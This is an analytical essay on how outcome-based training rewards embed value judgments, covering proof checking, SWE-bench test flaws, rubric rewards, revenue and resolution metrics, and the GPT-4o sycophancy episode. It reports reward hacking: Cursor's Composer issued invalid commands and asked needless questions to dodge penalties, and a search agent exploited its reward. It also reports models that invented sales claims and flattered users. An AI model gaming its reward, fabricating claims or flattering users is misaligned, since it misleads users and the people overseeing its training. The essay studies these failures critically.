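Outcome-based rewards are easy to criticize when they count likes, because somebody had to decide that likes matter. They are harder to criticize in mathematics and code, where a program can often check whether an answer is right. They are hardest to criticize for formal proofs, which are written in a special language so that a program can check every step. If the program accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who runs the check or what they want to be true.

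Somebody still has to translate the theorem into that language, and can get it wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If the translator forgets to exclude zero, the claim becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the program will rightly accept a disproof. This is a mistake about meaning, not a value judgment, and a careful reader can find it. The belief that a check can be free of value judgment is right on the narrow question of whether a theorem is true. People can still disagree about which theorems to prove, or what a proof is worth if nobody understands it.

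### What a correct proof is worth

Mathematicians argued about both questions in September 2026. OpenAI had just published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners released a declaration, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) accepts that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. It used to be a good proxy because the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, and other mathematicians would discuss and simplify it until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. The paper warns that companies racing to solve problems as a benchmark may produce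 the solutions without the understanding.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn writes that current models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions, which are often cryptic and full of unnecessary complications. He considers an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all" and compares the situation to Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, which the wider community has never been able to fully understand. Even if that proof is valid, it has had little of the impact one would hope for.

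Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want to understand and see solving problems as the means. Gowers worries that the declaration tells many mathematicians, including Gowers, that their temperament is wrong.

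Yet Gowers also gives a good example of what the medallists value. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes, and looked at the differences between them:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125
7, 19, 37, 61
12, 18, 24
6, 6

Taking differences of consecutive cubes three times gives a constant, 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. Gowers found that the same thing happens with fourth powers, fifth powers and so on, and later understood polynomials better for having discovered this without a teacher. A program that gives 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else would have scored all of this work 0.

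Others disagreed with the declaration more strongly than Gowers did. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind (not the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen) calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that no individual can fully absorb the thousands of pages in the classification of finite simple groups. He compares this to finding one's longitude, once a great scientific problem and now a skill nobody misses because satellites do the work. Nguyen thinks that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is a discovery too.

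Part of this dispute is about facts. A sailor who uses a satellite already knows that he needs to find his position, but Cohn argues that people who lack understanding often don't know which question would help them, so they can't just ask for the answers they need. If engineers made good use of proofs that nobody could follow, that would be evidence against Cohn's argument. But Gowers and the medallists could agree about every such fact and still disagree about whether mathematicians should put solving or understanding first.

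Two more critics applied the complaint to mathematicians themselves. M. Levent Doğan, whose response appears alongside Nguyen's, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities count papers and citations. Doğan thinks mathematicians can hardly blame machines for producing output efficiently when they have rewarded output for decades. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, likewise doubts that the profession has taken good care of its students and ideas. These criticisms may show that mathematicians have used a poor metric themselves, but they give no reason to build the same metric into AI training.

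The choice of theorem also affects people besides whoever proves it. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Terence Tao, one of the 25 signatories, warns that AI companies are using up good open problems faster than mathematicians can replace them. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. But losing a race does not always do harm. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska then solved, and considers the result a gain for everyone because it opened up work that others could join.

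### Which answers count as right

Most rewards for mathematics check only the final answer, not the proof. A program has to find the answer in the model's text and decide whether it matches the one on file. If the answer on file is 3/4, the designer has to decide whether 0.75, 75% and 6/8 also earn the reward. A teacher who has just taught a class to simplify fractions might reject 6/8, while an engineer would accept it. The program may also miss a correct answer in the model's text. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) advises developers whose reward is stuck at zero to check, among other things, the part of the program that extracts the answer.

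These choices matter more when answers can be nearly right. Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, trained language models to read service alerts from New York's transit authority and predict how long each disruption would last. They had 21,092 past disruptions to learn from. Demanding the exact number of minutes would have made little sense, so they set a tolerance, δ, and compared several rewards. One gives full credit for any error smaller than δ and nothing otherwise. Another gives partial credit:

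reward = 1 − (error / δ)^α, or 0 if that is negative

A higher α is more generous to predictions inside the tolerance. Suppose a disruption lasts 40 minutes and two models predict 32 and 20.

| Rule | Reward for predicting 32 | Reward for predicting 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit within 5 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Full credit within 10 minutes | 1 | 0 |
| Full credit within 30 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| Partial credit within 30 minutes, α = 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
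| Partial credit within 30 minutes, α = 2 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

Some of these decisions are technical. Fang and colleagues found that the all-or-nothing reward made training unstable and the predictions worse, which is a good reason to prefer partial credit regardless of one's views on train delays. But how large an error is tolerable depends on what people will do with the prediction. All the rules in the table also treat overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad. If the wait is 40 minutes, a passenger who is told 20 might miss a hospital appointment, while one who is told 60 might pay for a taxi they didn't need. A designer who thought the underestimate was worse could penalise it more.

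Which method performed best also depended on the metric. The language model trained with partial credit put 35% more of its predictions within five minutes of the truth than the best competing method, but conventional statistical methods had smaller errors on average. This can happen when a method is very accurate on most disruptions and badly wrong about a few. If one method's errors on five disruptions are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 92 minutes, and another's are all 10, the first gets four out of five within five minutes but has twice the average error. A passenger deciding whether to wait might prefer the first method, while a manager who has to arrange replacement buses for the longest disruptions might prefer the second.

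Even the true duration depends on a rule. Fang and colleagues measured it from the first alert to the one announcing that service was back to normal. They had an AI model identify that final alert by majority vote over eight attempts, and left out disruptions that had no such alert. In one case the authority announced a detour for roadworks at 1:08 am, expected it to end by 5 am, and announced the return to normal service at 9:23 am. The recorded duration is therefore 8 hours and 15 minutes, even if the road was clear by 9.

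Fang and colleagues also penalised long responses. The penalty rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. Suppose the program subtracts this penalty from a partial-credit reward with a tolerance of 30 minutes and an α of 1. A perfect prediction that runs 2,048 tokens into the penalty range then scores 0.5, the same as a short response that is 15 minutes off. A penalty is reasonable, because long responses cost money and make people wait. But setting its size is another case of commensuration, because it means deciding how much accuracy to give up for brevity.

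### What tests leave out

For code, the reward usually comes from tests, and tests check only the cases their author included. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that puts customers' names in alphabetical order and tests it on Adams, Brown and Clark. A function that puts Østergaard in the wrong place can still pass. The programmer may have forgotten such names or decided that too few customers have them to matter.

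*SWE-bench Verified*, a widely used test of AI coding that OpenAI published in 2024, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each comes from a real bug report, and a person has since fixed the bug. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a *patch*, a change to the code. The patch succeeds if it passes tests that check the bug is fixed and others that check nothing else has broken.

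*Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares passing tests with doing work that a project could use. It covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. AI agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood. METR's reviewers looked for faults in five areas: the main function, the tests, the documentation, the formatting, and the general quality of the code. A test of the main function would miss most of these faults.

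The sample was small, and METR's own staff did the judging. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 problems, and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have accepted only 68% of the human patches.

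METR used that 68% as a baseline, so if maintainers would accept 34% of a model's patches, METR reports this as 50%. With this adjustment, the models' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

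The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the fault or broke other code. The tests had wrongly passed these patches, a factual error that better tests could correct. Other patches worked, but the maintainers rejected them because the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards. A maintainer has to read and repair that code for years, while a user may only want the fault gone today, so they can agree about what a patch does and still disagree about whether it is good enough.

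METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the figures may not describe current models.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

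In 49 of these problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to add more information to the diagrams that a program draws of code. Its tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the request, so many correct solutions failed. In 26 others, the tests checked for things that weren't in the problem description. One human patch had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the models mentioned only one. OpenAI explains elsewhere that programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what any good solution must do.

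METR found far fewer false rejections. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed patch on only one. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI chose its problems for having repeatedly defeated a strong model, and bad tests are one reason a model fails. If none of the other 362 problems were flawed, the flawed share of the whole set would be about 16%, or 82 problems.

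Strict tests also rewarded models for having seen the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible from the description alone. One of these problems had tests that required an option called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. Unlike the students in Texarkana, the models may have learned the answers without anyone intending it, since the projects' code is public and developers use it for training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

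### Training on what can be checked

Developers can use verifiable rewards only for tasks where they can check the result, so the method favours some skills over others. Suppose a model writes two solutions to a coding problem, one clear and one almost unreadable, and both pass the tests. Both get a reward of 1, so training does not favour the clear one. If the unreadable style passes slightly more often, training will favour it.

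Cohn's observation that models solve problems better than they explain them fits this account but doesn't prove it, since explaining mathematics to people may just be harder. METR's data offer a weak test. From 2024 to 2025 the models' scores on the tests rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than their scores from maintainers, as one would expect if training mostly improved what tests can measure. But the difference was only marginally significant, and it shrank to 4 points, with a much larger margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release. METR also found that the step from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, so models can get better at things the tests leave out.

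Skill at checkable tasks may carry over to other work, which would make the selection less important. But in the transit study, Fang and colleagues found that general-purpose models predicted disruptions much better than models specialised in mathematical reasoning, which struggled with the ambiguous wording of real alerts.

A developer may train a model on mathematics only because answers are easy to check and the method works, without believing that mathematics matters more than, say, explaining a diagnosis kindly. But if they can foresee that one skill will improve faster than the other, they accept that result by going ahead, much as the editor of a ranking accepts the competition it encourages.

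### Writing the judgments down

*Rubric-based rewards* extend this kind of training to tasks that no simple program can check. The designer writes a checklist, gives each item a weight, and has another AI model decide which items an answer meets. The reward is usually the weighted share of items met:

reward = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Here *c* is 1 if the answer meets an item and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the item's weight.

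Suppose somebody asks a medical assistant about chest pain, and the rubric has three items: telling them to seek emergency care (weight 4), explaining possible causes (2) and using plain language (1). An answer that only tells them to seek emergency care scores 0.57. One that explains the causes in plain language but doesn't mention emergency care scores 0.43. If the designer lowers the weight for emergency care to 2, the scores become 0.40 and 0.60, and training will favour the more dangerous answer.

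Verma ran into a related problem in 2026 in experiments with an AI agent that searches for information. Rewarding the agent only for how well its answers matched a reference led to a collapse. A reward with several parts avoided the collapse, but the agent learned to exploit it. Verma's remedy was a *correctness gate*, which makes the rest of the reward depend on getting the answer right. Under a strict version of the gate, an agent can't make up for a wrong answer with good formatting or diligent searching. The experiments were small, using one or a few processors, so larger systems may behave differently.

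A gate is a value judgment too. Its designer refuses to trade one good for another, like the parent who says that no exam result could make up for a child's misery. This refusal seems right for emergency care in the chest-pain example, but less so for a history essay with one wrong date.

People can apply the same written criteria differently. The maintainers in METR's study picked their reasons for rejection from a short list, but still rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had once accepted. They disagreed less than this suggests, since they rated about 85% of those patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. A reward with partial credit would preserve that information, which a yes-or-no decision discards.

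For some purposes OpenAI has returned to human judges. In its GDPval benchmark, experts write tasks from their own professions and trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole, an approach that OpenAI calls resource-intensive "but increasingly necessary". A reviewer can notice a fault that nobody thought to put on a checklist. The advantage of a published rubric is that outsiders can argue with it. A patients' group that sees a weight of 1 for plain language can ask for a 3, but a reviewer's overall impression contains no such number to dispute.

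## Revenue, retention and task completion as training rewards

A company with customers can get a training reward from its records of what people spent, how long they stayed and which tasks its software marked as done, without a rubric or a panel of reviewers. These records are much like the signals on Silver and Sutton's list, and several companies now train AI systems on them. The totals are hard to dispute once someone has defined them, but each measures something narrower than its name suggests.

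### What each metric records

To measure revenue, people have to decide which money to count and over what period. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, tested an AI sales agent called Javo in a trial with 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites. The main measure was revenue per visitor, minus refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the trial ended on 30 September. A customer who bought on 1 May therefore had six months to return the goods before the count closed, while one who bought on the last day had one month. Tannenbaum also capped each visitor's contribution so that a few huge orders would not dominate the result.

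Revenue reflects the seller's interests directly, but buyers' interests only through what they pay. A shop takes in the same $100 from selling a lamp to someone who would gladly have paid $300 as from selling one to someone who regrets it within a week but never gets around to returning it.

Javo's training used a cruder signal than the trial did. Tannenbaum took pairs of sales messages from similar points in real conversations. The preferred message came before a sign of progress, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. Under this method, a customer who leaves after realising their old sofa is fine counts as a failure.

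The training also included examples of rules, such as never offering a discount that the shop doesn't allow. Without these examples, the agent scored 7.13 out of 10 on a benchmark of simulated sales, compared with 7.01 when they were included. But it passed only 58% of the tasks on a test of following a shop's policies, compared with 73% when they were included. A developer who looked only at the sales score would have had a slight reason to leave the examples out.

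In the trial, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, and returns and complaints did not rise. Tannenbaum, whose company sells Javo, had decided in advance that higher revenue would not count as a success if returns, complaints or unsupported claims exceeded set limits. The limit for returns was a rise of half a percentage point, and sales figures could not show whether that was too generous or too strict.

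Some purchases take longer to judge. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks potential buyers for staff selling expensive durable goods, which a buyer may keep for ten years. The system learns from the staff's results. In a 160-day trial, it raised the number of sales by 4.7% in one province and 8.7% in another.

Retention is the share of people who are still customers, or still use a product, after a set time. It can reveal harms that develop too slowly to show up in a month's revenue. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, cites a finding by Google that a half-second delay cut repeat traffic by 20%, and that the loss continued after the delay ended. But people may stay because they are happy, have forgotten about the subscription or find it difficult to cancel. They may also leave because the product worked, as when a dating app introduces two subscribers who stay together.

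The length of time a metric covers matters as well. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Its developers update it daily using rewards based on clicks. In a 30-day test, orders attributed to the system rose by 10.31% and seven-day retention rose by 3.73%. The paper treats the rise in retention as a sign of long-term engagement. Seven-day retention covers a longer period than a click, but it is still too short to show whether a shopper will be glad of the habit a year later.

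Someone has to decide when a task counts as complete. Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each problem resolved by Fin, its AI customer-service agent. According to Fin's pricing page, a problem counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Not replying for 24 hours counts as leaving. A problem is therefore counted as resolved when a frustrated customer gives up, unless the software detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help.

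Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* criticises the containment rate for counting it as a success when a customer gets a vague answer and leaves, and says that the resolution rate measures whether the problem was "genuinely solved". But under the rules on the pricing page, that conversation would also count as resolved if the customer left silently.

It is unclear how often this happens. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a post on Intercom's user forum, evidueMaker (2026) pointed out that when a customer gives up on the chat and emails three days later, the email starts a new conversation that isn't linked to the first. Someone whose company handles about 2,000 conversations a month replied that their audits had found only a handful of false resolutions, mostly involving customers who had ignored good advice. Another reply raised a worse possibility, in which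 the agent promises a refund and the customer leaves happy, but the refund never goes through.

The metric mainly serves the business that pays for the agent, and businesses want different things from it. One forum member cared more about keeping conversations away from staff than about resolving them. This person had worked at a company where over half the enquiries came from user errors or from people unwilling to read the documentation.

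Intercom has trained its own model, Apex, with reinforcement learning on resolution outcomes. VentureBeat reports that Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' problems, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4. Intercom's head of AI, Fergal Reid, told the podcast Chain of Thought that his team built a model to predict whether an answer has resolved a problem, and that its prediction is one part of the reward. Other parts concern the answer's length and use of bullet points, so someone also had to decide how much length and formatting should count.

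Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* calls the model "objectively the highest performing, fastest, and cheapest" for customer service. Speed and cost are fairly simple to measure, but whether it performs best depends partly on what counts as a resolution. For the next version, Fin reports 8.6% more "confirmed resolutions", a stricter measure that excludes customers who didn't reply.

Intercom has also gone against the metric. It made Fin faster because it wanted customers to have a fast experience, even though the podcast's notes say that slower answers led to more resolutions. Perhaps a slow answer seems more considered, or perhaps some people gave up waiting. Training a system only to maximize resolutions would have favored slower answers.

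### An invented example

Suppose a broadband company tests three versions of a customer-service agent. Each version handles 1,000 customers, many of whom want to cancel or move to a cheaper plan. The first version steers customers towards a more expensive plan, the second offers a discount to anyone who wants to leave, and the third does what they ask.

| Version | Revenue in the first month | Still customers after a year | Requests completed |
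|---|---|---|---|
| Sells dearer plans | $54,000 | 500 | 600 |
| Offers discounts | $38,000 | 800 | 700 |
| Does what customers ask | $42,500 | 700 | 900 |

A manager who chooses revenue as the reward chooses the version that sells more expensive plans. Choosing retention selects the version that offers discounts, and choosing completed requests selects the version that does what customers ask.

Measuring revenue in a different month can also change which version earns the most. Suppose the customers remaining in the twelfth month pay an average of $60 a month under the first version, $40 under the second and $50 under the third. The first version, which earned the most in the first month, then brings in 500 × $60 = $30,000, less than the second ($32,000) or the third ($35,000).

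A study could show which early metric best predicts profit over ten years, much as Obermeyer and colleagues tested cost as a proxy for health. But the result wouldn't determine whether a company should keep customers by making it hard for them to leave.

### How many interruptions a suggestion is worth

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published a training reward in enough detail to show what its numbers imply. The editor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and may show a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions distract the programmer, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

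Suppose an accepted suggestion earns *a*, a rejected one costs *b*, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*

This is positive when *pa* + *pb* > *b*, that is, when

*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

The rule has the same form as the one for deciding whether to sell a drug that might be toxic. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example with *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.25, so the model should show a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. They say the real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

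Only the ratio of the two numbers affects the threshold. With 0.75 and 0.25, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. If both were 0.5, it would make up for only one, and the threshold would be 50%. Jackson and colleagues mention that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, was found in 2022 to skip suggestions that scored below 15%. If that score was the chance of acceptance, as they guess, Copilot showed suggestions even when almost six would be rejected for each one accepted.

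An experiment could measure how much time a programmer loses to a bad suggestion and saves with a good one. That would help to set the ratio, but programmers differ. A beginner may be glad of one useful suggestion after five bad ones, while someone working on a hard problem may find even one bad suggestion too many. Setting a single ratio for everyone therefore determines how well the model serves each of them.

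Sometimes the ratio doesn't matter. Jackson and colleagues report that their new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted slightly more suggestions in total and rejected fewer. That is an improvement for any positive *a* and *b*, provided the suggestions were as useful as before.

Defining a rejection also involves a choice. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes other edits or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who spends 12 seconds carefully reading a long suggestion may therefore be counted as rejecting it.

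In 2026 Cursor applied similar training to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In a comparison with the earlier model, the updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

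The training also went wrong in two ways. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a correctly formatted instruction. Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid instructions, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It would have made far fewer edits if the engineers had not noticed and changed the reward.

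Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users, who notice when their work isn't getting done. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward "by definition, leads to a better model". The second claim depends on the reward meeting that condition. Users presumably noticed the broken instructions, but Cursor had thrown out the examples that would have recorded their annoyance. With the clarifying questions, the engineers had to decide for themselves when a question is helpful and when it is a way of avoiding work. Defining a better model by what users want also leaves out everyone else, such as the people whose personal data the finished program will store.

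### Training for simulated sales, votes and engagement

A reward for winning customers can favour a false claim if customers cannot check it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training for commercial or political success makes language models less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories.

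A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. Another AI model played an audience of 20 people with different personal profiles, who commented on the messages and chose between them. In one method, El and Zou trained the first model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared the trained and original models on 1,024 new cases per task and used an AI model to look for harmful content. The table gives results for the second method.

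| Task and model | Trained model's win rate against the original | Type of harmful content | Messages with it before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
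| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. In one example, the product description for a watch case did not mention what the case was made of, and neither did the original model, but a trained model said that it was soft, flexible silicone. In another, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model wrote that 80 people had died.

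Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, and three runs of the check gave almost the same figures. The rise in Llama's sales task is much less certain, because the original model's rate ranged from 1.8% to 2.5% across the three runs. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, so success with an audience does not always require more falsehoods.

The effect depends on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by an average of 18%, but disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

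"Sales" here means choices between two pitches, and no one bought or received a product. El and Zou also asked real people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and the respondents chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. That supports the claim that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but these people couldn't inspect the products either. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know enough to punish false claims.

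El and Zou also counted populist rhetoric as harmful, and found that it increased. Anyone can check whether an article says that 78 people died, but whether it is harmful to attack "the radical progressive left" is a political judgment. They acknowledge that populism can express genuine public feeling, but argue that it oversimplifies issues and erodes trust in institutions.

Javo's results suggest that developers can train a model for sales without making it dishonest. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its messages, compared with 0.56% for a general-purpose model doing the same job. But Tannenbaum had also trained Javo on 34,000 examples of the rules it had to follow, and a filter checked its statements about prices and policies. These additions account for at least part of its honesty.

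### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to agree with and flatter users *sycophancy*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal to the training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

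These ratings differ from those of hired raters because they come from people who wanted the answers. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that adding the ratings as a training reward, along with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

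The weights determine how this happens. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while the users' ratings give the flattering answer 2 points more. If the ratings have a weight of *w* and the main reward has the remaining 1 − *w*, the candid answer leads by

(1 − *w*) − 2*w* = 1 − 3*w*

Training favours candour when *w* is below a third and flattery when it is above. Changing *w* can therefore reverse the model's behaviour even if both signals stay the same.

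Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour and a trial with a small number of users generally gave good results, but some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive figures over what it called the testers' "subjective flags", and later said this was the wrong decision. The figures had more procedural objectivity, but the testers had noticed a real problem that none of the company's tests was designed to measure.

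One case does not show that testers are usually right, and the research Meehl began is a reason not to overrule the tests whenever someone has a bad feeling. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and allowing qualitative concerns to block a release even when the figures look good.

The ratings may not be the main cause. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and named several changes that may have combined to cause the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three families of open models and found that it arose mainly before training on people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that optimising a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. These findings are compatible, since a model may become sycophantic early and later training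 may strengthen the tendency.

The period the feedback covered also mattered. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person who is furious with their boss may give a thumbs-up to an answer that tells them to resign immediately, but think worse of that answer later, when they have to pay rent without a salary.

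### Whether customers' choices are a fairer measure

Supporters of commercial rewards can reply that customers' choices are still a better guide than the opinions of hired raters. Economists say that choices reveal preferences, because a person who buys something gives up money for it. A rater gives up nothing by choosing an answer and does not have to use the result. Companies can also observe far more customers than they could hire raters. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and the programmers who accept or reject its suggestions know what they are trying to build. On this view, revenue and retention reflect the choices of many customers, whom a few raters do not represent.

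This is a good argument against relying only on raters, but a weaker argument that revenue is neutral, because adding up choices requires a rule about how much each person's choice counts. Revenue weights people by what they spend. Suppose 10 of an app's 1,000 users spend $500 a month each and the other 990 spend $5 each. The ten bring in $5,000 and the others $4,950. If a change makes the ten spend 10% more but drives away 90 of the others, the app gains $500 a month and loses $450. A system rewarded for revenue would learn to make that change, while one rewarded for retention would learn to avoid it.

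Counting every user once when measuring retention is also a choice. If a company rewards hours of use instead, somebody who uses the app six hours a day counts twelve times as much as somebody who uses it for half an hour. The heaviest users may be those who value the app most, or those who most wish they could stop. Tannenbaum's cap on very large orders also reduced the influence of the biggest spenders, though it was probably meant to make the results less erratic.

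Choices also reveal less when people are mistaken about what they are choosing. Someone who buys a watch case because a sales pitch falsely says it is silicone has revealed a preference for silicone, not for that case. Customers are most likely to learn from such mistakes and buy elsewhere when the fault is easy to notice and there is another seller. They are less likely to leave a flattering adviser, since they may never find out that the advice was bad. The system may also change what its users want, just as published forecasts and rankings can change what people do.

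Revenue, retention and task completion don't measure effects on people outside the transaction. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often, including when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody else. A user who likes this reassurance can give it a thumbs-up or renew a subscription, but the person they deceived has no such way to influence the reward. The paper adds that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it increases engagement.

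Hired raters are also outsiders to most of what they judge, but a developer can choose raters who resemble the wider population, count each one equally and ask them to consider everyone an answer affects. The raters may or may not do this well. A company can also protect outsiders while training on revenue by adding penalties or rules, as Tannenbaum did when banning false claims of scarcity. It would have to decide which harms to include and how heavily to penalise them, since its sales records don't measure harm to people who never bought anything.
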